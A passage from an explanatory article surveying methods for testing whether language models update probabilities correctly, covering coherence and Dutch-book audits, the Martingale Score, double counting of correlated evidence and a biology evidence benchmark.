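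The models updated in the right direction, and their answers were close to what Bayes' rule required. But in at least 99% of trials, their estimate of the share of nurses who perform surgery was zero. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so any probability below 100% that the person who performed surgery is the doctor contradicts the model's own estimates. People usually estimated that a few nurses perform surgery, and their posteriors were more consistent with their own estimates.

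Some of the inconsistency may be due to rounding. A model that says 0% might mean 0.4%. If 20% of doctors perform surgery, the likelihood ratio would then be 50, and with a prior of 67%, which was typical for Claude, the posterior would be about 99%. An answer of 95% would still be too low, since it implies a ratio of only about 9.

The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude gave its likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%, but when it gave them last, the median was 95%. So asking a model for the parts of a calculation can change the answer we are trying to explain. We could ask for each part in a separate conversation, but the Dutch book results show that answers from separate conversations often disagree. It would be safer to ask both ways, and to repeat the questions often enough to tell a consistent mistake from ordinary variation.

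The "hypocrisy" in the title concerns another task. After solving a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, the models rated a person who said that, if a man and a woman had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, people gave median ratings of 3 to 4, GPT-4o gave 2 and Claude gave 1. Vitali and Banaji say that the models condemned someone for reasoning the same way the models just had.

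This charge seems weaker against the models than against people. The models' answers in the earlier task were that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are both certain to be doctors, and the person is wrong to think the man is more likely to be one. Someone who thinks that some nurses perform surgery, and that more doctors are men, has less reason to call the person's judgment inaccurate. The models' harsh ratings of the judgment's fairness may still reflect a social norm rather than a calculation.

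People don't always combine probabilities well either. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat, Rust and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed laboratory experiments in which Bayes' rule gave the best decision. Bayes' rule described people's choices better than any other single rule, but a significant share of people gave too much weight to the evidence or to the prior. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are well behind current models, so neither study shows how the best models compare with people.

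### Training a model to update

Developers can also use reference posteriors to train a model. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes Bayesian teaching, which fine-tunes a model to update its probabilities as evidence arrives. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested it with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the assistant has to work out how much the user cares about each.

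The researchers trained one copy of a model on the flights the user actually chose. They trained another on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which had only the information available to the assistant and was sometimes wrong. Suppose the user has chosen a cheap direct flight over two expensive flights with stops, so the assistant can't tell whether the user cares about price or about stops. If the assistant then recommends a cheap flight with one stop and the user prefers an expensive direct one, training on the user's choices treats the recommendation as a mistake even if the evidence supported it, while training on the program's recommendations does not. The first copy was therefore trained by the standard of truth and the second by the standard of evidence, the two standards that McHugh and Way contrast.

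*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained in these two ways. On new problems, the model trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the model trained on the user's choices agreed 69% of the time. The original model, Gemma 2 9B, was close to the 33% expected from guessing. This comparison favours the model that learned from the program, but the two models also made different mistakes. When the model trained on recommendations disagreed with the program, it tended to favour the program's second choice, while the other model spread its probability more evenly over the two remaining flights.

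The researchers also tested whether the mistakes came from wrong beliefs about the user or from using correct beliefs badly. They used probes to read each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity, and calculated the best flight from that estimate. Choosing flights this way raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on the program's recommendations, so that model was already making good use of its estimate. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it wasn't fully using the information it had about the user.

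To check whether the estimates influenced the recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to represent a strong preference, such as a dislike of high prices. They tested whether each model changed its recommendation when the new preference required it, and kept it otherwise. The model trained on the program's recommendations did this with 77% accuracy and the other with 52%, where chance is 50%. So the first model's estimate seems to be at least partly a held expectation, whereas the other's had little influence on its choices. The researchers found the same pattern in two other small models. However, they tested only this task, and don't claim that the training produces a fully Bayesian decision-maker.

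Models without special training can also fail to use what they infer. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models of different sizes evidence over several turns. Larger models were better at working out the hidden structure behind the evidence, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

### Calculation and judgment

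One can object that invented worlds test arithmetic rather than the ability to judge evidence. A scientist with a surprising result has to think of possible explanations, estimate how probable the result would be under each, and decide whether the result is independent of earlier ones. ProteinWorld's prompt provides all of this, so when Gemini could run code, it mostly had to turn a precise description into a program.

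This is a good reason to doubt that success in ProteinWorld would carry over to real science. Filbry and colleagues say that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates in scientific discovery. Their results support this for problems where someone has already specified the probabilities, but finding those probabilities is often most of the work. The findings of Chen and colleagues also support this doubt. If models do worse when they apply Bayes' rule exactly to their own priors and likelihoods, the problem is in those priors and likelihoods, which are supplied in ProteinWorld.

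Wu (2026) makes a more general version of the objection in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*. Bayes' rule describes how the probabilities of hypotheses should change, but it doesn't explain how anyone came to understand those hypotheses. Wu concludes that correct posteriors alone don't show that an agent understands causes. In ProteinWorld, for example, a model can work out that a sample is probably Xylocorein without knowing what a protein is.

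A failure in an invented world is still informative. When Gemma treated a likelihood ratio of 29 as 1.8, it couldn't have been relying on other facts about Xylocorein, because Xylocorein is invented. The calculation also matters in practice, since many of the gynaecologists Gigerenzer tested got a problem wrong even though it gave them all the numbers they needed.

When the evidence is more realistic, it is less certain what the reference posterior should be. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain used poker, a game the model could already have learned about. They calculated one posterior for the opponent's hand from the visible cards alone, and another from the cards and the opponent's actions. Llama 3.1 70B's stated probabilities were closer to the first, which suggests that it made too little use of the opponent's actions. But the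 difference was small, and the second posterior depends on what one assumes about the opponent's strategy. A model that reasonably assumed a different strategy would have reached a different answer without making a mistake.

An evaluator can also keep the invented patient but leave the model to judge whether two documents describe the same test. For example, the prompt might include the laboratory report and a letter from another clinic that mentions the same positive result, with only the dates and sample number to show that both describe one test. The reference posterior is still 9.2%, but a model that counts the letter as a second, independent result will answer about 50%, even if its arithmetic is correct.

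## Tests that need neither outcomes nor a reference answer

An evaluator can calculate a reference posterior if she wrote the evidence herself, but nobody can calculate one for the chance of a war or for most questions people ask language models. She can still ask a model several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent with each other. She can also check whether its probabilities change in a direction that anyone could have predicted from their initial values.

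### Laws that a set of answers has to obey

Suppose a model gives a 9.2% chance that the patient is ill and a 95% chance that a scan would show a lesion if she is ill. The laws of probability then determine or limit the answers it can consistently give to other questions.

| Law | What it requires here |
|---|---|
| Complements | The chance that she is healthy is 90.8% |
| Conjunctions | The chance that she is ill and the scan shows a lesion is no more than 9.2% |
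| Conditionals | The chance that she is ill and the scan shows a lesion is 9.2% × 95%, or 8.7% |
| Equivalent wordings | "Is she ill?" and "Is it true that she is ill?" get the same probability |

The traditional argument for these laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a combination of bets that guarantees them a loss, like the ones Filbry and colleagues found in Gemini's forecasts. Suppose a model assigns 9% to illness and 80% to health, and sells $1 tickets at those prices. A bettor can buy both tickets for 89 cents and is sure to collect $1, because one of the two outcomes must happen. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no such combination of bets exists.

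Incoherence also makes probabilities less accurate, so it matters even for a language model, which has no money to lose, or a person who refuses to bet. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 result by Joel Predd and colleagues, which implies that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones improves their total Brier score whatever happens. If the answers are 9% that the patient is ill and 80% that she is healthy, the nearest coherent pair is 14.5% and 85.5%. The total penalty for the two answers then falls from 1.468 to 1.462 if she is ill, and from 0.048 to 0.042 if she is healthy. But the correction moves the first answer away from the warranted 9.2%, because one can't tell from the two numbers alone which was wrong.

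### Two audits

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model. The test used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of them, a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked once per item which label was right. They got Qwen's probabilities both from its first token and by asking it for numbers.

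| | Coherent answers | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 100% and the sum for a statement and its negation | 0 points | 6.4 points | 29.3 points | 12.2 points |
| Pairs with both below 50% | 0 of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with both above 50% | 0 of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average sum for the three labels | 100% | 114% | 71% | 103% |

When the label was "entailment", meaning that the statement follows from the passage, Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged 11% for "the label is entailment" and 42% for "the label is not entailment", a total of 53% instead of 100%. Its stated probabilities tended to err in the opposite direction. Much of the incoherence therefore seems to come from how the researchers obtained the numbers.

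Random variation explains little of Jev's result. The variation between repeats of the same questions would produce a gap of about 1.3 points, a fifth of the gap the researchers found. Sensitivity to wording may explain more. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same thing when exactly one of X, Y and Z applies, but Jev's answers to them differed by 6 points on average. The researchers didn't test ordinary paraphrases, so they couldn't separate trouble with negation from a general sensitivity to phrasing. They also ran Qwen with its reasoning turned off, and cite another study in which GPT-5's answers for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 100%.

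A more confident system can look more coherent than it is, since answers near 0% and 100% leave little room for a gap. Li and colleagues therefore compared the two systems on pairs where Jev's probability for the original statement was similar to the one from Qwen's first token. The difference between the systems was still about 23 points.

One of their checks also measures accuracy without using the right answers. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so if every label is proposed for every item, a third of those statements are true, whichever labels are correct. Jev gave the statements an average probability of 38%, so its probabilities were too high overall.

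Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models 60 days of returns for a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate conversation. They measured the incoherence of the whole set of answers by the largest profit a Dutch book against it could guarantee for each dollar of tickets bought or sold, counting each ticket at the amount it pays if it wins. To make the set coherent, at least one answer must change by that much, and none has to change by more. For the answers of 9% and 80%, the profit is 5.5 cents on the dollar, and the repair above changed each answer by 5.5 points.

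In one case, a model gave a 40% probability to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a return in either range. The first two probabilities add up to only 78.33%. If tickets that pay $1 are priced at the model's probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole is certain to make about 1.1 cents.

The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents on the dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, with 13 other models in between. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents of the profit. The models' Brier scores differed much less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

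The results also depended on the questions and the prompt. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold. GPT-OSS-120B's answers became less coherent when the researchers added questions about two stocks together, or when they included a news headline about the company. A headline can be useful evidence, so a drop in coherence doesn't necessarily mean that the individual forecasts got worse.

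Wording may matter to language models because they are trained to predict text. Dragonevskiy imagines training text by two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. The first wrote 80% of the formal passages, and the second wrote 80% of the casual ones. A model that predicted this text perfectly would give the claim a probability of 80% in a formal context and 20% in a casual one. These are correct predictions of the text, because style is evidence about who is writing. But a user's style is not evidence about whether the claim is true, and a bettor could buy a $1 bet on the claim from the model for 20 cents in a casual context and sell it back for 80 cents in a formal one. A larger model trained on more of the same text would still have this fault, because ordinary training rewards it.

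### Conservation of expected evidence

Coherence also limits how people can expect their own probabilities to change. *Conservation of expected evidence* is the principle that someone's present credence must equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In the earlier example, the unopened scan report could raise the doctor's estimate to 94% or lower it to 1.5%, but the weighted average was still 23%, the same as the estimate before opening it.

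The same holds before the patient takes the test, when the doctor's estimate is 1%. He should assign a 9.8% probability to a positive result, which would raise his estimate to 9.2%, and a 90.2% probability to a negative one, which would lower it to 0.11%.

0.098 × 9.2% + 0.902 × 0.11% ≈ 1%

The test will probably lower his estimate a little, but the small chance of a large rise offsets this. If he expected his estimate to rise on average, he would already have reason to raise it. The principle assumes that he expects to respond correctly to what he learns. Christensen's scientist couldn't expect this of herself if someone might have drugged her coffee.

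Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a version of this principle to test how models learn from a series of observations in a prompt. They call it the *martingale property*, after the mathematical term for a sequence whose expected next value is always its present value. Their example is a drug trial of 100 patients, in which a model is given the results for 50 and has to predict the rest. Suppose it gives patient 51 a 60% chance of recovery. If it first generates results for other patients, then predicts patient 51 from the real and generated results together, its prediction may vary each time but should still average 60%. An average of 70% would mean that the model had in effect learned something about the drug from results it made up.

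Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-4 the results of simulated coin flips and had them generate more. After 50 flips, most models passed the checks when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often didn't. Failures were more common when they generated 100 more. In tests with numbers drawn from a bell curve, most models clearly failed even on short sequences, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test about symptoms and disease. The researchers conclude that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian. They accept that a model could only approximate the property, and that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

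In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but ask how much they reduce accuracy. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian's prediction doesn't depend on it. Suppose the correct probability is 70%, and a model says 60% when the examples come in one order and 80% when they come in another. The average of the two predictions is right, but using only one order worsens the model's log score by about 0.036 bits per prediction, averaged over the two orders. They prove that a model's average loss from using a single order always equals the loss of its averaged prediction plus an extra loss due to the variation between orders.

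After seeing 256 random zeros and ones, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters predicted the next digit with an average loss only 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian prediction's. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.011 bits. The researchers had mixed a small uniform probability into the models' predictions to prevent very large penalties. The smaller model did worse at predicting numbers from two variables, where the difference was 0.67 bits with 25 examples and 0.32 with 100.

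Chlon and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues. Chlon's group mostly measured how well a model predicts the next real observation, and a model can do this well but still drift when it generates a long series of its own. The group's measure also needs a Bayesian reference for each prediction, so it can't be used where nobody can calculate one.

### The Martingale Score

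*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to reasoning in ordinary language. A model that reasons without searching gets no new evidence, but its probabilities can still change as it works things out, and the principle applies to those changes too. The person who thought 8,051 had a 42% chance of being prime could expect about 72% of such numbers to pass the checks for 7, 11 and 13. Passing would raise her estimate to 58% and failing would lower it to zero, so her expected estimate after the checks is 72% of 58%, or about 42%, the same as before.

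To calculate the score, they record a probability before and after reasoning on many questions and fit a straight line:

change in probability = slope × starting probability + constant + error

The *Martingale Score* is the slope of the change in a model's estimate against its initial estimate. If reasoning moves estimates of 20% down to 17%, and estimates of 80% up to 83%, the slope is 6/60, or 0.1. A positive slope is called *belief entrenchment*, because the model's reasoning tends to push its estimates further towards the side it already favoured.

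The tests covered six models in three domains. The models forecast events from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, judged opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step (*chain of thought*) or debated a copy of itself. It had either no special instructions or instructions to think critically or to argue only for its existing view.

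The chain-of-thought scores were positive in 51 of 54 settings, and 48 were statistically significant. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. These averages are per reasoning step, so the effect of a whole chain could be larger. All three negative scores came from paper reviews by models told to argue only for their existing view, an instruction one would expect to produce the most entrenchment. With debate, none of the forecasting scores differed significantly from zero.

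In forecasting, settings with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse than 0.25. He and colleagues write that this relationship held in every setup, but they also list as a limitation that they didn't demonstrate it for paper reviews.

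The probabilities came from a judge, usually GPT-4o, which read each model's reasoning and filled in a probability after every step. It was told to give its own estimate as an independent observer, including one from before the first step. So the score partly measures how the reasoning affected the judge's estimates, which may differ from what the model expected. The judge also received all the steps at once, so later steps could have influenced its estimates for earlier ones. Other language models and two human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.88, but they had the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimates match what the models expected.

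The six models, which include GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, date from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, showed less entrenchment than the others. Most current models also reason at length, but the researchers didn't study such models systematically.

### What a non-zero score can mean

A nonzero score doesn't have to come from bad updating. Suppose a forecaster says 90% or 10% about events that happen half the time. She then sees decisive evidence and moves to 100% or 0%. Her 90% estimates rise by 10 points half the time and fall by 90 points half the time, for an average fall of 40 points. Her 10% estimates likewise rise by 40 points on average. The slope is therefore −80/80, or −1, even though she updated correctly every time.

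| Forecaster | High estimate | Low estimate | Average changes after decisive evidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Says 90%, happens 50% of the time | Says 10%, happens 50% of the time | −40 and +40 points | −1 |
| Calibrated | Says 80%, happens 80% of the time | Says 20%, happens 20% of the time | 0 and 0 points | 0 |
| Timid | Says 60%, happens 80% of the time | Says 40%, happens 20% of the time | +20 and −20 points | +2 |

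None of these forecasters violates conservation of expected evidence. When the overconfident one says 90%, she gives her forecast a 90% chance of rising to 100% and a 10% chance of falling to 0%, which averages 90%. The principle concerns her expectations, but the regression uses actual outcomes, so the two agree only if her expectations match the actual frequencies.

The timid forecaster matters most for the results of He and colleagues, since nearly all their chain-of-thought scores were positive. A model that starts too close to 50% and becomes more confident as it reasons would also get a positive score, though it would be odd to call this entrenchment. In their data, reasoning did tend slightly to move estimates towards the truth. But a timid forecaster that then updated perfectly would have an excellent final Brier score, and in forecasting, scores further from zero went with worse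 Brier scores. Timid starting points therefore can't be the whole explanation for the forecasting results. It is much harder to tell for r/ChangeMyView, where there are no outcomes to check.

Errors in measuring the starting probability push the slope down. If the measured value is too high by chance, the change from it will look too small, and if it is too low, the change will look too large. Suppose the true starting probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the measurement errors have one of 10, and the true changes are unrelated to the starting points. The slope will then be:

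−10² / (30² + 10²) = −0.1

Yamin and colleagues found about this much variation when they asked models the same medical questions again. An effect this large could reduce an average score of 0.1 to zero. This kind of error therefore can't explain the positive scores and may hide some entrenchment. An error that affected both measurements equally would not have this effect.

A score of zero doesn't prove good reasoning either, because a model that never revises its estimates scores zero. An overconfident model could also score zero if it responded to evidence weakly enough to cancel the negative slope that its bad initial estimates would otherwise produce.

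### Coherent but unwarranted

A system can pass all the coherence checks without using the evidence. Li and colleagues point out that a system that gave every label a probability of one-third, and every negation two-thirds, would satisfy every law they tested but provide no information about any item. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. He will almost certainly be wrong, but nobody can make a Dutch book against him.

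Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a program that looked for profitable bets on their answers. This made their probabilities for a statement and its negation about a hundred times harder to exploit, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term to the training prevented this without making the models less accurate. Even so, a model with 7 billion parameters became almost perfectly coherent while giving probabilities near 0 or 1 on most items, which suggests that some of its coherence was only overconfidence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends using coherence penalties to supplement other training signals.

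The doctor who neglects the base rate gave coherent answers about the illness and the lesion, and his expectations about the test can be coherent too. Suppose he believes that half of all people have the condition. He would say 91% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one, and before the test his expected future credence is 50%, the same as his present one. But if his evidence includes the 1% rate, the warranted probability after a positive result is 9.2%. An evaluator who saw only his answers couldn't distinguish him from a doctor at a clinic where half the patients really are ill.

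She could learn more by following his estimates over many patients, even if she never found out who was ill. He expects about half of them to test positive, but only about 10% do, so his average estimate would fall from 50% to 18%. The Martingale Score can't detect this drop because it needs starting probabilities that vary, and his are all 50%. The average change would show that something was wrong with his expectations, but she would still need the 1% rate to work out that he should have said 9.2%.

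## Changing the evidence and measuring the response

An evaluator can find out whether a model uses its evidence by changing the evidence, keeping the question the same, and comparing the two answers. Coherence checks can't show this.

### Stating the warranted change in advance

The evaluator puts each version of the evidence in a separate conversation and decides beforehand how far the answer should move. Suppose the original prompt gives the 1% prior, the test's error rates and one positive result. The warranted answer is then 9.2%.

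| Change to the prompt | Warranted shift | Warranted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the positive result | −10 decibans | 1% |
| Add a second, independent positive result | +10 decibans | 50% |
| Make the result negative | −19.6 decibans | 0.11% |
| Raise the false positive rate from 9% to 30% | −5.2 decibans | 2.9% |
| Mention the same positive result twice | None | 9.2% |
| Put the result before the prior | None | 9.2% |
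| Add details about the patient's hobbies | None | 9.2% |

A model that outputs 9.2% for every input would pass the last three tests, so an evaluator needs some changes that should move the answer and some that shouldn't. These tests also don't measure whether the model's initial estimate is right. A model that wrongly starts at 5% and moves to 34.5% after one positive result has still responded correctly to that result.

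A model's answers to the same question can vary by more than some of these warranted changes, so the evaluator should ask about each version many times and compare the average answers.

### One test reported twice

Suppose the prompt contains the laboratory report and a letter from another clinic that quotes it. Given the report, the letter is equally likely to quote a positive result whether or not the patient is ill, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of illness stays at 9.2%. If the letter instead reports a positive result from a second, independent test, the probability rises to just over 50%. A model that gives 50% in both cases has counted the first result twice, while an answer of 9% in both means that the model failed to use the second result.

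Two tests can also share only some of their errors. Suppose a healthy woman has a 50% chance of a second false positive after a first, while the test still detects 90% of ill women each time. The second positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.50, or 1.8, and the warranted answer is about 15%.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models problems that cover this whole range. In each problem, a statement is either true or false, and two sources each send three reports about it. Each report is correct 65% of the time. The errors in a source's reports have a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At 0 the reports err independently, and at 1 they always agree, so the second and third add no information. The prompt gives all these figures and the prior, so every problem has an exact answer.

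The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and the probability they warrant given a 50% prior and no other evidence. The last column shows the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, gave such reports with its reasoning mode off.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Warranted probability | Haiku's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% | 3.9 |
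| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 2.9 |

When the reports were effectively copies, Haiku counted three of them as almost three independent reports, which would put its answer at 86% instead of 65%. Two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, counted the three as 3.4 and 5.5 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna, which also answered without reasoning, made the opposite mistake, repeating the prior in more than half of its answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which could reason briefly, were within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior on all but two and one of the 2,976 problems, respectively.

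A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, and measured how it changed each model's error, defined as the average squared distance from the exact posterior. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every problem. When the reports were independent, this discarded good evidence and raised their error by 0.044, about a third of the Brier score that a perfect reasoner would expect on those problems. Haiku also followed the instruction closely, and its error rose by 0.030 with independent reports but fell by 0.030 with copies. Luna gave the answer the instruction called for in only 1 of the 415 independent-report problems where that answer differed from the prior, yet its error fell by 0.014. How well a model follows such an instruction is therefore a poor guide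 to whether its conclusions improve.

In a more careful note, the models were told that a copy adds nothing, but that different reports from one source may add something. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it seldom helped much. Grouping the reports under source headings also made little difference, reducing the average penalty by less than 0.002 at every level of correlation, and by about the same amount for copies as for independent reports. Shao and colleagues also mention an earlier study, *Record Grouping*, whose records partly copy each other but contain complementary information. They say it used a "unit-weight" reference instead of a numerical posterior. If that means counting a whole group as one record, the reference has the same fault as the instruction, because it ignores whatever the other records add.

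### Evidence from real experiments

Nobody knows the exact likelihoods for most scientific evidence. Igoe and colleagues used a benchmark called EDB-Bio to study how models respond to such evidence. It covers the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. A real experiment tests each hypothesis directly. The researchers hide its result, show the model up to 16 related results, and ask for the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. The hidden results support half of the hypotheses.

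One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil reduces the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a particular line of cancer cells. The evidence included results from two other cell lines, in which the drug had increased the gene's activity. A model reasoned that this counted against the hypothesis and gave it a 20% chance of being true.

To measure updates, the researchers took 256 hypotheses from each area and asked about each one with no evidence, then with one result, and so on up to 16. The weight a model gave to each added result is the change in its log-odds after seeing that result. For example, a rise in probability from 20% to 30% is a change of 2.3 decibans.

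The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, the open model Qwen3-30B, and three versions of Qwen3 that they had trained on the benchmark and named Ibis0. On average, every model raised its estimate after supporting results, lowered it after opposing ones, and changed it little after inconclusive ones.

### Whether the updates are the right size

The likelihoods were not known, so Igoe and colleagues used outcomes to check the size of the updates. If a model raises its estimate by 10 decibans, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be ten times as high as for hypotheses where the model started from a similar estimate and barely changed it. They sorted each model's updates into five groups by size, compared the outcomes, and fitted a line to the results. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, a slope below 1 means the model overreacts, and a slope above 1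 means it underreacts.

Suppose half of the hypotheses are true when the model barely updates. After updates of 10 decibans, 91% should be true. If only 76% are, the odds have risen by 5 decibans instead of 10, and the slope is 0.5.

Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The Ibis0 version that answers without reasoning had a slope of 0.89, the only one statistically compatible with 1. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between these two.

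The models without special training also gave probabilities that were too low overall. This is compatible with overreacting, because a model can start too low and then move too far. Suppose half of the hypotheses are true and each supporting result should raise the log odds by 3 decibans, but a model starts at 5% and moves 6 decibans each time.

| Supporting results seen | Model's estimate | Warranted estimate |
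|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 45% | 80% |

All three of its estimates are too low, although each update is twice as large as it should be. Its slope is 0.5 because the method compares hypotheses with similar starting estimates, so the low start doesn't affect the slope.

Starting low may have been reasonable. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug data show a significant effect, but the researchers chose hypotheses so that half would be true. A model that didn't know how they were chosen had good reason to start well below 50%. The results for genetic variants fit this explanation. They come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, and Opus 5 did better on them, with a Brier score of 0.20 compared with 0.34 for the drug hypotheses. Telling the models to start from 50% made them somewhat better calibrated, but worse at ranking the hypotheses.

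The slope also shows only whether updates are warranted on average. Suppose a model at even odds updates by 3 decibans for each of two results, when one warrants 7 decibans and the other none. Overall, the hypotheses will be true about as often as the model's estimates imply, so its slope can be close to 1 even though both updates are wrong.

Random variation pushes the slope down. If a model gives 45% and then 55% only because its answers vary, it appears to have updated by 1.7 decibans. Each estimate in this test came from a single answer, so the slopes probably exaggerate how much the text-writing models overreact. Random variation can't explain the slope of 0.41 for another version of Ibis0, a classifier that outputs a probability directly and always gives the same one for the same prompt.

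The slope also leaves out every result after which a model's answer stayed exactly the same. For the Ibis0 version with the slope of 0.89, that was 68% of the results. Many results in the benchmark are inconclusive, so keeping the same answer may often have been right, but the slope doesn't measure whether it was.

### Relevance, order and conflicting results

Biologists ranked the kinds of evidence in the benchmark by relevance. For a drug hypothesis, the most relevant was the same drug's effect in another cell line, followed by drugs that work the same way, other drugs in the same cells, a summary of the drug's effects across all genes, and unrelated controls. The sizes of the models' updates matched this ranking only loosely. Among the trained models, the Ibis0 version that answers without reasoning matched it best, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 depending on the area. Opus 5 gave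 more weight to the broad summaries than to some more specific results.

Even a perfect reasoner wouldn't match the ranking exactly, because a highly relevant experiment can have an inconclusive result. The ranking may also be wrong in places. For genetic variants, every model gave a variant's links with other traits more weight than the experts did, and Igoe and colleagues accept that either the models or the experts could be wrong.

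To test for order effects, the researchers placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list with nine uninformative ones. They also tested how models combine conflicting evidence by showing each model a supporting result, then an artificial result with the opposite effect, then both, and checking whether the weight of the pair equalled the sum of the separate weights.

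| Model | Average Brier score | Extra weight when the result comes first | Gap between the pair and the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.69 dB | 7.5 dB |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.20 dB | 2.9 dB |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | −0.03 dB | 0.3 dB |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −0.27 dB | 1.6 dB |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.18 dB | 0.9 dB |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | −0.27 dB | 1.0 dB |
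| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 1.01 dB | 4.2 dB |

The order effects were small. For scale, one deciban (dB) would raise an estimate of 50% to about 56%. A model can forecast well without handling its evidence consistently. The classifier had the best Brier score, but it also had the largest order effect and combined conflicting results less consistently than any model except untrained Qwen3 without reasoning.

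The researchers trained the two Ibis0 versions that write text by rewarding low Brier scores. This training never specified how much any particular result should count, but it still raised the slope without reasoning from 0.13 to 0.89. To see whether such training carries over to new subjects, they trained classifiers on two areas and tested them on the third. The classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. The researchers acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses were true in every area.

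They also used the classifier to choose which experiment's result to reveal next, by estimating how much each result would reduce the classifier's uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way provided about 2.5 times as much information as the one the best frontier model picked when asked directly. But they measured information by the fall in the classifier's uncertainty, which favours the classifier's choices. The method was only slightly better than asking Opus 5 when judged by the probability given to the right answer.

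### How firmly a model holds an estimate

Two people can give the same probability on different amounts of evidence. Suppose one has seen an unfamiliar coin land heads once in two tosses and the other has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started by treating every possible bias as equally likely, each should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. After one more head, the first should say 60% and the second 51%.

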